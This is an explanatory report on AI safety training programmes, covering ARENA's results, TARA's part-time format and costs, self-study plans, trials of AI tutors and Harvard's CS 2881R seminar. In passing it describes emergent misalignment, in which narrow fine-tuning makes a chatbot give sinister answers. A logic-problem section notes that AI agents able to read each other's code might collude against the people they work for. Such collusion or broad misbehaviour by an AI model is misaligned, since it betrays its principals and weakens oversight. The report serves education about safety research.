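In 2023, O'Rourke and McDougall wanted to improve ARENA's evaluation by testing participants on the open-ended exercises and judging capstone projects on originality, depth of understanding, teamwork, code quality, and clear, replicable results. Three years later, ARENA's published results still come mainly from surveys. ARENA could give participants a short practical test at the end, such as finding the induction heads in an unfamiliar model, and pay applicants who narrowly missed a place to take it too. This would provide the kind of comparison Thomas-Walters suggests.

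### Jobs after the course

At the end of the eighth round, the 26 participants were in these positions:

| Position | Participants |
|---|---|
| Had a full-time AI safety job that would start within four months | 6 |
| In a hiring process for an AI safety job | 6 |
| Applying for AI safety jobs | 8 |
| Planning to apply later | 5 |
| Not planning to | 1 |

All six people with jobs had secured them before the course began, so it did not lead to those jobs, though it may have prepared them to do the work better. Two of the six people in hiring processes said that being at ARENA and LISA had led directly to those processes. ARENA calls these two "counterfactual placements", but neither had a job offer yet.

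Participants' average confidence that AI safety was the right field for them rose from 7.4 to 8.7 out of 10, and 18 said their career goals had changed at least partly. These answers have the same weaknesses as the skill ratings, and they come too early to show what people will do. ARENA names Apollo Research, METR and the UK's AI Security Institute among the employers of its former participants, but doesn't say how many work at each.

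### Pace and unfinished exercises

Participants in the eighth round rated their enjoyment at 8.8 out of 10 and the teaching at 8.7, down from 9.7 and 8.9 in the seventh round. Living and working conditions may explain some of the drop. Participants in the summer round slept badly in rooms without air conditioning during several heatwaves, had a 40-minute journey to the office, and sometimes found the office too noisy to concentrate.

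Participants' main complaint about the teaching was its pace. Around ten of the 26 criticised the morning lectures, often because they were rushed, especially in the week on reinforcement learning, though about as many praised them. In interpretability week, some people got through only about half of the intended material. This was already a problem in 2025, when *How to work through the ARENA program on your own* counted nine days of exercises for the five days available. Participants suggested longer lectures, reading before the lecture, or a short outline the evening before. Six wanted a longer course, mainly for time to review and catch up.

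Participants disagreed about pair programming more than anything else. Many called it the best way to learn the material, but the longer lectures that some suggested would leave less time for it. A less disruptive remedy would be to mark fewer exercises as essential, because people who know what they can skip are less likely to feel behind.

Participants found the evaluation exercises less polished than the earlier ones and often couldn't tell whether their work was on the right track. They wanted more guidance on what makes an evaluation good, including what to compare results with and when a difference is statistically significant. The 2025 participant had similar trouble with the exercises on agents and called them "fuzzy", because there are so many ways to build an agent.

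Some of this difficulty comes from the subject. An automatic test can check a function that finds induction heads, because there is a right answer, but it can't decide whether a set of questions measures deception or whether a plan to measure dangerous abilities has missed something. An experienced researcher who criticises participants' evaluations would help more than extra tests.

Confidence ratings are also a poor guide to teaching. In the evaluations, participants' confidence averaged 7.3 at the end of week 3, the highest of the three safety subjects, but only one of 26 chose that week as their favourite part of the course.

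### What has changed since 2023

| | ARENA 2.0 (2023) | ARENA 7.0 (early 2026) | ARENA 8.0 (mid-2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 weeks | 5 weeks, first optional | 5 weeks, first optional |
| Intake | Many undergraduates | 29 people, 7 with or studying for doctorates | 26 finishers, 12 with or studying for doctorates |
| Evaluations | No chapter | One week | One week, with new material on AI control |
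| Training large models across many processors | Four days | No chapter | No chapter |
| Chapter on alignment science | No | No | Yes |

In 2023, participants rated the chapters on reinforcement learning and large-scale training lowest. They had wanted to build more from scratch, but the exercises relied on ready-made libraries that hid the details. O'Rourke and McDougall also thought they had tested these chapters too little. They dropped large-scale training as a separate chapter and planned to move its most important parts elsewhere. By the eighth round, reinforcement learning was the second most popular subject, with eight of the 26 participants choosing it as their favourite.

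The intake now includes more doctoral students, who bring research experience from subjects such as neuroscience and particle physics and can move into safety jobs sooner than undergraduates. But some of them would probably have entered the field without ARENA, and a smaller share of the free places now goes to people with few other ways in.

Between the two rounds in 2026, ARENA made its largest ever addition to the exercises. *New ARENA material* lists these topics:

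- linear probes, activation oracles and attribution graphs, which are ways to study a model's internals
- emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow task makes it behave badly in unrelated ones
- the science of misalignment, which includes checking whether apparent bad behaviour has an innocent explanation
- how reasoning models reach their answers
- the "personas" of language models
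- investigator agents, AI systems that test other models through long conversations.

ARENA also added exercises on AI control and on reinforcement learning in which a program determines the reward, for example by checking answers to math problems.

These additions address part of an older criticism. The 2025 participant was surprised that a course with "alignment" in its name had almost nothing on how to align AI systems, and nothing on AI control or scalable oversight. A reader replied that people could learn such ideas from an introductory course and come to ARENA for the skills. An introductory course can teach the concepts, but someone who wants to do research on oversight also needs to practise it. O'Rourke and McDougall had planned more work on scalable oversight in 2023, and participants in the eighth round were still asking for it.

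Interpretability still has a larger share of the exercises than of the timetable. It suits this way of teaching because experiments are quick and need little computing power. O'Rourke and McDougall also believed that new researchers favoured it partly because courses like theirs had produced so much material on it. *How ARENA course material gets made* adds that topics in areas such as interpretability should be under active research. This reinforces the pattern, since subjects with many researchers get exercises, which attract more researchers. One participant in 2026 asked whether ARENA should emphasise interpretability less as the industry's priorities change.

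ARENA used to tell learners to write their code without AI assistance so that they would understand each step. McDougall now suggests that more people use language models to get through the material faster and complete by hand only the exercises that seem worthwhile. He argues that the notebooks are still useful because someone has checked that the code runs and because they teach learners to doubt their results. In one exercise, an attempt to steer a model fails and the learner has to find out why.

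Letting a language model write the code makes sense for routine jobs such as plotting a graph. It is riskier for the central exercises, because a beginner can't easily judge which steps are safe to skip. Someone who lets a model write the induction-head function will pass the test without having to work out which diagonal to average, or why.

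## TARA: the ARENA material taught on Saturdays

ARENA pays for travel and housing, but participants have to spend five weeks in London without a salary. The Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA) teaches much of the same material on Saturdays in participants' own cities, so they can keep their jobs or continue their degrees. It first ran in Sydney and Melbourne from 1 March to 31 May 2025.

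Yanni Kyriacos, who then led AI Safety Australia & New Zealand, asked for funding in late 2024 in *Help launch the Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (TARA)*. He argued that ARENA was out of reach for most technical people in the region because it was very selective and required them to go abroad and take a long break from work. His organisation had interviewed 21 promising people that May, and he expected the course to address five of their ten biggest obstacles. He also thought Australia would soon set up a government AI safety institute that would need technical staff.

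Ryan Kidd, who helps run MATS, paid for the whole course. He considered Australian applicants strong, since MATS had accepted about 12 of them, and noted that Australians can get British and American work visas fairly easily. But someone who can't leave home for five weeks probably can't emigrate for a job either. For these people, the course is most useful if they can find local, remote or part-time work. Kidd was an unpaid adviser to Kyriacos's organisation, so he wasn't an independent judge of the proposal.

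### How the course fitted into 14 weeks

Participants met from 9.30 to 5 each Saturday. They began with an hour's lecture and then programmed in pairs, changing partners every week. The only teaching assistant, Dan Wilhelm, taught the groups in both cities online.

TARA's *Teaching Assistant*, a job listing for the 2026 course, describes this remote help. The assistant messages each pair on Slack to ask how they are doing, joins a call if they are stuck, and posts the solution for everyone else. At the end of each Saturday, participants report their progress and predict what they will find difficult in the coming week. On weekdays they study alone and can send the assistant questions.

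Two of the organisers, Gardner-Challis and Castaing (2025), in *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline*, explain what they cut. They covered about one day of ARENA's material per week, so the full five-week course would have taken 25 weeks. They chose these parts:

| Weeks | Subject |
|---|---|
| 1–3 | Optimisation, neural networks and other foundations |
| 4–8 | Transformers and mechanistic interpretability |
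| 9–11 | Evaluations |
| 12–14 | Project |

TARA initially left out reinforcement learning, and several participants then asked for it. TARA listed it as a lecture topic for 2026 without lengthening the course, so other subjects presumably got less time.

TARA's slower timetable may let it teach the topics it keeps at least as thoroughly as ARENA does. On the 2026 schedule, participants program for nearly six hours each Saturday, and in 2025 they studied for another 3 hours 25 minutes in an average week before the projects began. That is about nine hours for material that ARENA participants have to finish in six or seven, and ARENA participants' main complaint was the pace.

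### Who got in and who finished

The organisers announced the course only about seven weeks before it began. They received 46 applications and admitted 21 people, or 46 per cent, compared with 5 or 6 per cent at ARENA's eighth round. They chose participants from written applications, without interviews or a coding test. The participants included software engineers, students up to master's level and academic researchers in machine learning. Fewer than half had full-time professional jobs, although the organisers had designed the course partly for people who couldn't leave such jobs.

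Each participant paid a A$150 bond. Those who attended at least 10 of the 14 Saturdays and completed a project got back A$165, and 19 of the 21 participants qualified. The extra A$15 each cost the organisers A$285 in total, which the other two participants' bonds, worth A$300, would have covered if the organisers kept them.

Ninety per cent of participants completed the course, while only about half stayed in the Harvard and MIT reading groups. The bond is cheap enough for a student group to copy, but it is hard to say how much it helped, because people willing to pay it may already be more committed. Because participants could miss four Saturdays and still finish, the completion rate doesn't show whether the course met Kyriacos's separate target of 80 per cent weekly attendance.

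### What participants thought

All 19 people who finished TARA answered the final survey, but the results don't include the two who didn't finish. The average likelihood of recommending TARA was 9.43 out of 10, and all respondents were very or extremely satisfied with how the organisers ran it. Thirty-seven per cent thought the length was about right, 37 per cent thought it was a little too long and 26 per cent thought it was a little too short.

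Fifteen of the 19 said they were more motivated to pursue a career in AI safety than before. One was less motivated, mainly because the material was so difficult. TARA later advertised the share who were more motivated as 89 per cent, which would be 17 people, without explaining the change.

In weekly surveys, the organisers asked participants how confident they were that they could explain the main ideas to a newcomer. Most answers fell between moderately and very confident. Participants had the most trouble in week 8, when they studied OthelloGPT, a small model trained on moves from the board game Othello. Like ARENA's ratings, these answers measure confidence rather than skill.

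Working in pairs caused some problems. The organisers had hoped that mixing experience levels would help people learn, but some participants felt that the skill gap held them back, and some weren't fully engaged. TARA had less room than ARENA to match people who work well together. Each city had about ten people and 11 weeks of exercises, so most participants would end up working with nearly everyone.

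Gardner-Challis and Castaing suggest coding tests and interviews for future applicants. These would narrow the gap in skill but could exclude the less experienced people who have the fewest alternatives. The organisers' other proposals, which don't have this drawback, are to offer clearer preparation, weekday study sessions and ready-made project ideas, and to drop the least useful exercises.

### Projects and jobs

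For their projects, some participants added tests to a public collection of evaluations or worked on Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internal workings of models. Others studied how language models plan or tried to measure metacognition in these models.

Soon after the course, one participant had accepted a place on a research programme and three had part-time AI safety roles, which the organisers attributed directly to experience from the projects. Another was writing a paper based on a project on removing bioweapons knowledge from language models. At a six-month follow-up, TARA reported that 29 per cent had won places on further competitive fellowships and 29 per cent had moved into AI safety roles. Two pieces of research from the projects had been published.

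The most recent figure comes from TARA's programme manager, who reports in *Zac Broeren's Quick takes* (Broeren, 2026) that 9 of the 15 graduates TARA tracked (60 per cent) had obtained a fellowship or an AI safety role within a year. Since 19 people finished, the share among all graduates could be between 47 per cent, if none of the other four did so, and 68 per cent, if all of them did.

Kyriacos originally aimed for more than half to move into AI safety roles within 12 months. TARA may have missed that target, because the nine successes include people who had only obtained fellowships, and may also include Broeren, who took the 2025 course before TARA employed him.

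TARA could estimate how many of the nine would have entered the field anyway by looking up how many of the 25 applicants it turned down in 2025 have entered it. The organisers chose between applicants without testing them, so those they accepted and those they rejected may not have differed much in ability.

### What a place really costs

The first run cost A$18,880, or A$899 for each of the 21 participants and A$994 for each of the 19 who finished. Gardner-Challis and Castaing put the cost of adding one more participant at A$381.52. The fixed cost, which stays the same however many people attend, was therefore:

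A$18,880 − (21 × A$381.52) ≈ A$10,870

Most of this was probably the teaching assistant's pay. The job advertisement, *Apply to be a TA for TARA*, offered A$70 an hour for about ten hours a week, or about A$9,800 over 14 weeks. Food and computing power probably made up most of the cost per participant, since Kyriacos had budgeted about US$224 (roughly A$345 at the time) per person for them.

More participants can share the fixed cost until the course needs a second assistant:

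| Participants | Total cost | Cost per participant |
|---|---|---|
| 21 | A$18,880 | A$899 |
| 26 | A$20,790 | A$800 |
| 40 | A$26,130 | A$653 |

The last row is an optimistic estimate. Kyriacos had planned for at most 36 people in groups of six, with each group getting about an hour and a half of an assistant's time per week. In 2026, TARA assigned about 26 people to each assistant. A$800 is therefore a more realistic figure for a full class at 2025 prices.

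These figures exclude the cost of the organisers' work and the rooms. The organisers were volunteers or were paid from other grants, and hosts in both cities provided space for free. One organiser later noted that the cost "would otherwise be much higher".

A fully paid version would also have to pay the people who recruit and select participants, run each city's Saturdays and handle the surveys and accounts. It might also have to rent rooms, for which Kyriacos had set aside US$3,380, or about A$5,200. If the organising took 15 hours a week for 20 weeks at A$50 an hour, wages would add A$15,000. With room rental included, the course would then cost about A$39,080, or A$1,860 per participant, roughly double the published figure.

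The organisers' own comparisons give a similar range. In the comments on their report, one of them estimated that TARA's format was 5 to 15 times cheaper than in-person fellowships, and that the volunteer-run version might be more than 20 times cheaper. If a fellowship costs 20 times A$899, the format's full cost would be A$1,200 to A$3,600 per person.

Most of the saving seems to come from teaching people where they live. Kyriacos estimated that flying people to a bootcamp and housing them would multiply the budget by five to ten. Manifund's *Singapore Technical Alignment Research Accelerator (STARA)*, a proposal for a separate four-week bootcamp on ARENA's material, requested US$15,304 to train 12 people from Singapore, or US$1,275 each. That is only about twice TARA's published cost, though the proposal may leave out unpaid work. A city with many students could consider a local bootcamp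 in the holidays and keep the Saturday format for people with jobs.

### The 2026 cohorts

TARA now runs twice a year, from March to June and from September to December, according to the event page *Getting into AI Safety*. The organisers hoped to teach the first round of 2026 in seven cities. Kyriacos (2026), in *Yanni Kyriacos's Quick takes*, reported about 75 accepted participants in six: Sydney, Melbourne, Brisbane, Manila, Tokyo and Singapore. Taipei was no longer on the list. Nine places were still open after the January deadline, so he extended it to 1 March.

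The first run depended entirely on Wilhelm. For this round, TARA planned to hire three or four assistants, each responsible for cities in similar time zones. Every city studies the same topic in the same week, so one assistant can stand in for another.

For the second round, Broeren named 12 possible cities, adding Taipei, Hong Kong, Bangalore, Delhi, Hyderabad and Auckland to the previous six. The final list depended on how many strong applicants each city had. TARA offered teachers A$80 an hour for about 13 hours a week, or A$14,560 over the course. With 26 participants per teacher, that is A$560 per participant, compared with about A$467 in 2025, so expansion has not made the teaching cheaper.

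Participants still seem to like the course. In mid-2026 Broeren reported that TARA had so far scored 90 per cent for likelihood of recommending it and 95 per cent for satisfaction with its management. The first run scored 94 and 100 per cent, so if the new figures cover all participants to date, the 2026 participants were slightly less satisfied.

It is less clear whether they finished the course. TARA had advertised the first run's 90 per cent completion rate when it recruited for early 2026, but Broeren gives no completion rate in the results he published before the next round. The format has spread to new countries, but no public evidence yet shows that people in Manila or Tokyo finish as reliably as the first group in Australia did. TARA also has not published what the 2026 course cost.

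### Can it train 1,000 people a year?

Gardner-Challis and Castaing claim that TARA keeps more than 70 per cent of the quality of existing training programmes and could grow to train over 1,000 people a year.

Their surveys can't support the first number, because they covered only TARA's participants and didn't use ARENA's questions. A rough comparison of content gives a lower figure. If one of ARENA's five weeks goes to the capstone, 20 days of taught material remain, and TARA covered about 11 of them, or 55 per cent. But TARA's participants had more time for each topic, and nearly all of them finished. Someone who wants to work on interpretability may lose little by choosing TARA, but it didn't cover reinforcement learning at all in 2025.

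To train 1,000 people a year, TARA would need to take 500 per round. With one teacher for every 26 participants, it would need about 19 teachers who have completed most of ARENA's curriculum. Finding them would be difficult, because ARENA's two rounds in 2026 had only about 55 participants in total, though the same people could teach more than once. With 12 or 13 participants per city, as in early 2026, TARA would also need about 40 city groups in each round. Even if all 12 cities on the latest list had each run a group of that size, the total for 2026 would have been about 225 people.

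Money is a smaller obstacle. At A$1,860 each, 1,000 places would cost A$1.86 million a year, far less than the $50 million Kairos raised for two years of work.

Finding applicants looks harder, because TARA would need nearly 2,200 applications a year if it continued to admit 46 per cent. ARENA, which recruits internationally, received only about 940 for its two rounds in 2026. TARA can reach people who would never apply to ARENA, but in early 2026 it had to extend its deadline to fill about 84 places.

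## Studying alone from the free material

An engineer who lives far from any TARA city and can't spend five weeks in London can still use the same exercises, because ARENA puts them online for free. Such an engineer might program well in Python, have never trained a neural network and have about eight hours a week to spare. Nobody will set them a timetable or notice if they stop.

### Choosing where to start

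*Self-study*, a directory of free AI safety resources, lists 24 courses, guides and reading lists, far more than a beginner needs. The main choice is between a survey of the field and programming exercises. A survey suits people who don't yet know what safety researchers work on. Someone who already wants to work on interpretability can start with the exercises and learn about the rest of the field later.

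Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Short Course is the shortest technical survey in the directory. It lasts 75 minutes and covers the alignment problems that may appear as AI becomes more capable, with recorded talks, exercises and a workbook. The engineer could watch the talks in an evening and then decide whether to spend several months on the subject. The AI Safety Atlas is a good next step for anyone who wants more detail, and they don't need to read all nine chapters before writing code.

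For programming, the directory lists ARENA and *Levelling Up in AI Safety Research Engineering*, a guide from Stanford AI Alignment that sets concrete goals for each skill level. The guide helps readers decide what to learn next. ARENA's exercises are more useful for daily practice, because their tests and solutions partly make up for the lack of a teacher.

### Checking the prerequisites

Many people put off starting because they think they need more mathematics. In a guide to the prerequisites for mechanistic interpretability, Nanda and Smith argue that people "wildly overestimate" the skills they need. For linear algebra, they suggest either the videos by 3Blue1Brown, a mathematics channel, or the textbook *Linear Algebra Done Right*. The videos take a few hours and the textbook can take a term, so it helps to find out which is necessary.

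The engineer can test their mathematics by calculating a dot product, explaining what a matrix does to a vector, and saying why a 3 × 4 matrix can multiply a 4 × 2 matrix but not the other way round. It also helps to know what a derivative measures, since training a network depends on how small changes in its parameters affect the error. Anyone who can do most of this can begin ARENA's chapter on neural networks and return to the videos when an exercise exposes a gap.

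### Setting a weekly load

ARENA asked participants in its eighth round how long they would have needed to learn each subject equally well alone. Their answers add up to 9.6 weeks for material taught in four, or 2.4 times as long. The last column spreads the work over eight hours a week, counting a full-time week as 32.5 hours because ARENA participants work six to seven hours a day.

| Subject | Time at ARENA | Estimated time alone, full-time | Time alone at eight hours a week |
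|---|---|---|---|
| Neural networks | 1 week | 2.6 weeks | 11 weeks |
| Transformers and interpretability | 1 week | 2.4 weeks | 10 weeks |
| Reinforcement learning | 1 week | 3.3 weeks | 13 weeks |
| Evaluations | 1 week | 1.3 weeks | 5 weeks |
| Total | 4 weeks | 9.6 weeks | 39 weeks |

A plan that lasts nine months is easy to abandon, so the engineer would do better to choose one subject after neural networks. Neural networks and interpretability together would take about 21 weeks, or less if the engineer skips the exercises ARENA marks as less important.

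### Replicating a result and publishing it

A finished notebook shows that the engineer's code passes tests that someone else wrote. In a replication, the engineer also has to decide what to measure and what would count as failure. A steering experiment on GPT-2 is small enough for a few weekends:

1. Write 30 formal sentences and 30 casual ones. Run each through the model and record its internal numbers at one of the middle layers.
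2. Average the numbers for each set and subtract the casual average from the formal one. The result is a list of numbers that may represent formality.
3. Add this list to the model's numbers at the same layer while it continues 50 new prompts. Try several strengths.
4. Mix these continuations with ordinary ones and rate how formal each is without knowing which is which.
5. Repeat the experiment with a list of random numbers of the same overall size.

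The fifth step guards against a common beginner's mistake. If random numbers change the ratings just as much, the original list wasn't specific to formality. The engineer should also check that the text still makes sense, because a strong enough push will turn any model's output into nonsense.

The engineer can then publish the code with a short account of the method, the result and the settings that failed. A potential mentor can judge this work more easily than a claim to have finished a course. For the next project, the engineer can change one thing in a published experiment, as Wiryadi did when he tested existing probes on Indonesian conversations.

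### Moving to an open problem

Finding an unanswered question is harder than repeating an experiment, so lists of open problems are useful. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 13 September 2026) lists problems for mathematicians with no experience in AI safety, grouped by branch of mathematics, such as logic, probability or geometry. The online repository MAIS holds the full background and accepts solutions and new problems.

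The first problem, MAIS-01, concerns the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, although both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Levine considers two programs that can read each other's code before they play. One program, FairBot, cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate. Two copies of FairBot seem unable to cooperate, since each must first prove that the other will.

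A theorem by the logician Löb shows that they do cooperate. Let φ be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate" and let □φ mean "φ has a proof". If a proof of φ exists, each FairBot will eventually find the proof it needs and cooperate. The formal system in which the programs reason can verify this, so it proves:

□φ → φ

According to Löb's theorem, a system that proves □φ → φ also proves φ. So there is a proof that both programs cooperate, and both find it. This matters for safety because AI agents that can inspect one another might cooperate usefully or collude against the people they work for.

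Real programs can't search for proofs forever. If FairBot checks only proofs of up to k symbols, two copies still cooperate once k is large enough. The task in MAIS-01 is to find explicit bounds on how large k must be. Levine suggests starting by choosing two simple programs and a weak logical system, writing a proof search with a limit, and recording the smallest k at which the programs cooperate. A software engineer could write that search after learning some logic. The general problem is much harder, and Levine's intended reader is a working mathematician. An engineer who prefers experiments would do better to extend a recent paper.

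### What participants think a course adds

The 19 people who finished TARA estimated, on average, that they had a 41.8 per cent chance of completing ARENA's curriculum alone, and nine put their chance at 30 per cent or lower. If the average is right, about eight of the 19 would have finished it without a course. TARA taught only about half of ARENA's material, so its 90 per cent completion rate can't be compared directly with these estimates.

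These estimates, like ARENA's, come from people who had chosen a taught course. Engineers who study well alone had less reason to apply, so the surveys probably exaggerate how much an average self-taught learner would gain from teaching. But ARENA is highly selective, so a typical engineer might need longer than 9.6 weeks. Participants in both programmes were also guessing about something they hadn't tried.

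ARENA participants' estimates for interpretability fell from 3.5 weeks in the sixth round to 3.2 in the seventh and 2.4 in the eighth. Better AI assistants may have made studying alone easier, but the participants and the exercises also changed. ARENA took the low estimate for evaluations, 1.3 weeks, as a sign that people could have learned much of that material on their own. It may also mean that the taught week added little, since participants wanted more feedback than they got.

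*Completing the BlueDot Technical AI Safety Course*, a software engineer's account, describes the discussions as "making the material stick in a way that solo reading doesn't". The regular sessions also kept the engineer on track through a busy few weeks. Someone studying alone could get some of these benefits by meeting another learner each week to explain an exercise.

### How many people finish free online courses

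Completion figures from large free online courses are a useful check on these guesses, but they depend heavily on who counts as a student. *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs* (2017) reports that around 90 per cent of people who enrol don't finish. *What Massive Open Online Course (MOOC) Stakeholders Can Learn From Learning Analytics?* (2016) describes a bioelectricity course that awarded certificates to 350 of its 12,700 registrants, or 3 per cent, but 80 per cent of its students had left before it began.

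Leaving out people who never start doesn't always raise the completion rate. *Recommended Guidelines for Effective MOOCs based on a Multiple-Case Study* (2022) describes a Java programming course in Portuguese that students rated 4.8 out of 5. Only 1,039 of the 32,032 people who completed at least one activity passed, which is again 3 per cent.

Completion rates are much higher among people who mean to finish. Slightly more than half of students in a typical course intend to earn a certificate, and about 30 per cent of those succeed, according to *Student Success Prediction in MOOCs*. *Interaction and Student Dropout in Massive Open Online Courses* (2018) cites research in which counting only students who showed modest commitment raised the completion rate from 5 per cent to nearly 50. *Widening Access to Applied Machine Learning with TinyML* (2021) reports completion rates of 59, 55 and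 44 per cent for three linked courses among people who had paid for a certificate.

An engineer who has checked the prerequisites and made a plan resembles the people who intend to finish, so 30 per cent is a reasonable first guess at their chance of finishing. That is somewhat below what TARA's participants guessed for themselves. It could be too high, because ARENA's exercises are long and difficult and people who do them alone don't get a certificate.

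Low participation in the first week is a sign that a learner may not finish. *From Early Participation to Later Completion* (2026) followed 438 learners who earned at least one point for participation in the first week of a programme. Of these, 209 later completed a self-paced course. The completion rate was 6 per cent among the third with the fewest points, 52 per cent among the middle third and 85 per cent among the top third. Motivated people probably earned more points and would have finished anyway, so forcing yourself to do more in the first week may not help. But an engineer who misses most of the planned hours that week has reason to consider applying for a taught course.

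### Plans, time limits and booked hours

Simple planning devices have helped in some online courses and failed in others. *Effects of a Behavioural Commitment Scheme on Study Regularity* (Meenakshi, Ayinampudi and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier research in which writing a concrete study plan raised completion by about 29 per cent and a self-imposed daily time limit raised it by 40 per cent. These are relative increases, so a 29 per cent gain would raise a completion rate of 10 per cent to about 13. In the largest experiment the paper describes, researchers invited some of 18,043 learners to schedule their lectures in advance, but this did not improve persistence.

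Meenakshi and colleagues tested a stricter scheme in a web-development course in India. Learners could enter the course only during a two-hour slot they had booked. Among 180 learners who started booking partway through the course, the average rose from 1.01 to 1.33 study days a week. The researchers didn't assign anyone to the scheme at random, and these learners had stayed long enough to use it, so the booking may not have caused the increase.

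Learners turned up for 88.8 per cent of slots they had booked the same day and 73.6 per cent of those booked a day ahead. The figure for two days ahead was 62.5 per cent, but from only 16 bookings. Our engineer could therefore keep two regular evenings free but confirm the exact time and exercise each morning.

None of these schemes involved a study group. Two friends could form one by meeting weekly, and each could give the other a refundable deposit, like TARA's bond.

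### What trials of AI tutors found

A self-taught engineer can now ask a language model a question instead of waiting for a teaching assistant. The largest recent trial suggests that a general-purpose model can teach some subjects about as well as a person. Northcutt, Hasmani and colleagues (2026), in *StudentBench*, studied 2,383 students who took a practice test for the GRE, a graduate school admission exam. They randomly assigned each student to an hour with an AI tutor, a human tutor or unrelated videos, and then gave a second test.

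After adjusting for first-test scores, students with an AI tutor gained 6.15 percentage points more than those who watched videos, or one and a half to two extra correct answers out of 27. They gained 0.58 points less than students with human tutors. The 90 per cent confidence interval for this difference ran from −2.18 to 1.03, within the ±4.09 points that the researchers had defined as equivalent. The result held for the mathematical questions but not for the verbal ones.

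The students in the video group weren't studying for the exam during that hour, so the trial doesn't show that an hour with an AI tutor is better than an hour with a good textbook. Students took the test straight after the session, so it didn't measure what they remembered a month later. Handshake AI, the company that ran the study, also recruited the students through its own platform.

A smaller trial also had a positive result. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports on a study by Google and Eedi, a mathematics platform, of 165 pupils in five British secondary schools. Pupils helped by LearnLM, a model Google trained for teaching, solved 66.2 per cent of new problems on later topics, compared with 60.7 per cent for those who had only human tutors.

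How a tutor responds to mistakes seems to matter. In *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026), students who received a personal AI explanation of each error did not learn detectably more than students who received a generic one. Neither explanation was reliably better than just showing the right answer. Students learned more when an AI tutor asked them questions after each error until they reached the answer themselves, but they also practised for nearly twice as long, which may account for part of the gain.

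*Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) reviewed this research and concluded that AI tutors can help, depending on the teaching method and how actively students take part. It found much less evidence on whether students remember the material later or can apply it to new problems, both of which a future researcher needs to do.

### Asking for an explanation or having the exercise done

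Coding assistants can also finish an exercise without teaching the learner anything. Shen and Tamkin (2026) tested this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a randomised experiment at Anthropic. They recruited 52 programmers who knew Python but had never used Trio, a library for running several tasks at once. Everyone had up to 35 minutes to complete two exercises with Trio, and half could use a chat assistant that could write the full solution. All 52 then took a quiz without AI.

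The group with the assistant averaged 50 per cent on the quiz and the group without it 67 per cent, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code. Programmers without the assistant had met a median of three errors during the tasks, compared with one in the other group, so they had more practice fixing them. The assistant didn't make people significantly faster on average.

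Shen and Tamkin also watched screen recordings and identified six ways of using the assistant:

| What the programmer did | People | Average time | Quiz score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the assistant write code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |
| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Asked only about concepts and fixed errors alone | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
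| Had the assistant write everything | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had the assistant repeatedly check or fix the code | 4 | 31 min | 24% |

The 12 people in the first three rows averaged about 69 per cent, roughly the same as the group without AI. These groups are tiny, and the 86 per cent in the first row comes from two people. People also chose their own approach, so the better programmers may have asked better questions.

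The experiment may exaggerate the harm for someone who studies by choice, because the programmers received a flat fee and instructions to work as fast as possible, which encouraged them to hand the work to the AI assistant. But it may understate the harm from current tools, because the assistant ran on GPT-4o, an old model, and people had to type their requests into a chat. A current coding agent can complete a whole notebook from one instruction, and Shen and Tamkin expect such tools to reduce learning further.

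Other experiments suggest the same. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) notes that AI help repeatedly improves people's immediate performance while their unaided ability stays the same or falls, though the result varies with how they use the AI. In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), participants solved logic puzzles alone, then with help on request, then alone again. They asked for help more often when it was cheaper, and those who asked did worse in the final stage. But people who find puzzles difficult are more likely to ask, so the help may not explain the whole difference.

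In the induction-head exercise, the engineer could ask an assistant what a row of the attention grid represents, or why the relevant diagonal moves when the repeated sequence gets longer. The engineer would still have to turn the answer into code, a step they would skip by asking the assistant to "complete this function."

When a test fails, the engineer should read the error message and guess the cause before asking the assistant. If the assistant writes the function, retyping it is unlikely to help, since Shen and Tamkin found no notable difference in quiz scores between people who retyped an assistant's code and people who pasted it. A better check is to delete the function the next day, rewrite it without help, and adapt it to a sequence that repeats three times.

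Deciding not to use AI may not be enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35 per cent of the programmers who weren't supposed to use AI used it anyway, and about 25 per cent still did in the next pilot, after a stricter warning. An engineer who wants to do the central exercises unaided should switch off the code editor's AI assistant before starting.

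## Harvard's CS 2881 and other university courses

People who study alone can also follow a whole university course. In autumn 2025 Boaz Barak, who works at both Harvard and OpenAI, taught Harvard's first course on AI safety, the graduate seminar CS 2881R. He put most of the lectures on YouTube, and he announced in *CS 2881* (2025) that the entry assignment and slides were on the course website. Online viewers don't get a project group, money for computing or comments on their work.

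### The entry assignment

In *AI Safety Course Intro Blog*, Barak required Harvard and MIT students who wanted a place to complete "homework zero" by 4 August, a month before the first lecture. They had to reproduce a version of emergent misalignment, the broad misbehaviour that can follow narrow training. For example, a researcher might train a chatbot further on careless medical advice and then ask it about something unrelated, such as its wishes for the future. The narrow training has had a broad effect if the chatbot gives sinister answers more often than the original model.

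Barak offered to refund up to $40 of each applicant's computing costs. He capped the class size because he wanted good discussions and had limited computing power. About 274 people filled in an interest form, and 65 enrolled. The staff considered applicants' background and interest as well as their homework.

The syllabus for Harvard's *CS 2881R* (2025) lists as prerequisites familiarity with proofs, probability and information theory, and the ability to train a basic neural network. One student later wrote that some experience with Python was enough, since the course encouraged students to use AI.

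### Lectures and weekly experiments

The class met 13 times, for 2 hours and 45 minutes each. Topics included how developers train language models, how attackers get around the models' safeguards, and whether AI could speed up its own development. Later sessions covered economics, emotional reliance on chatbots, and military uses.

In *Learnings from AI safety course so far* (boazbarak, 2025), Barak reviewed the first few weeks of the course. Students read papers before each class and posted comments on a shared website, so he could see what confused them. In one class they wrote their own specifications for how a model should behave. Barak thought the discussion might influence his ideas about OpenAI's specification.

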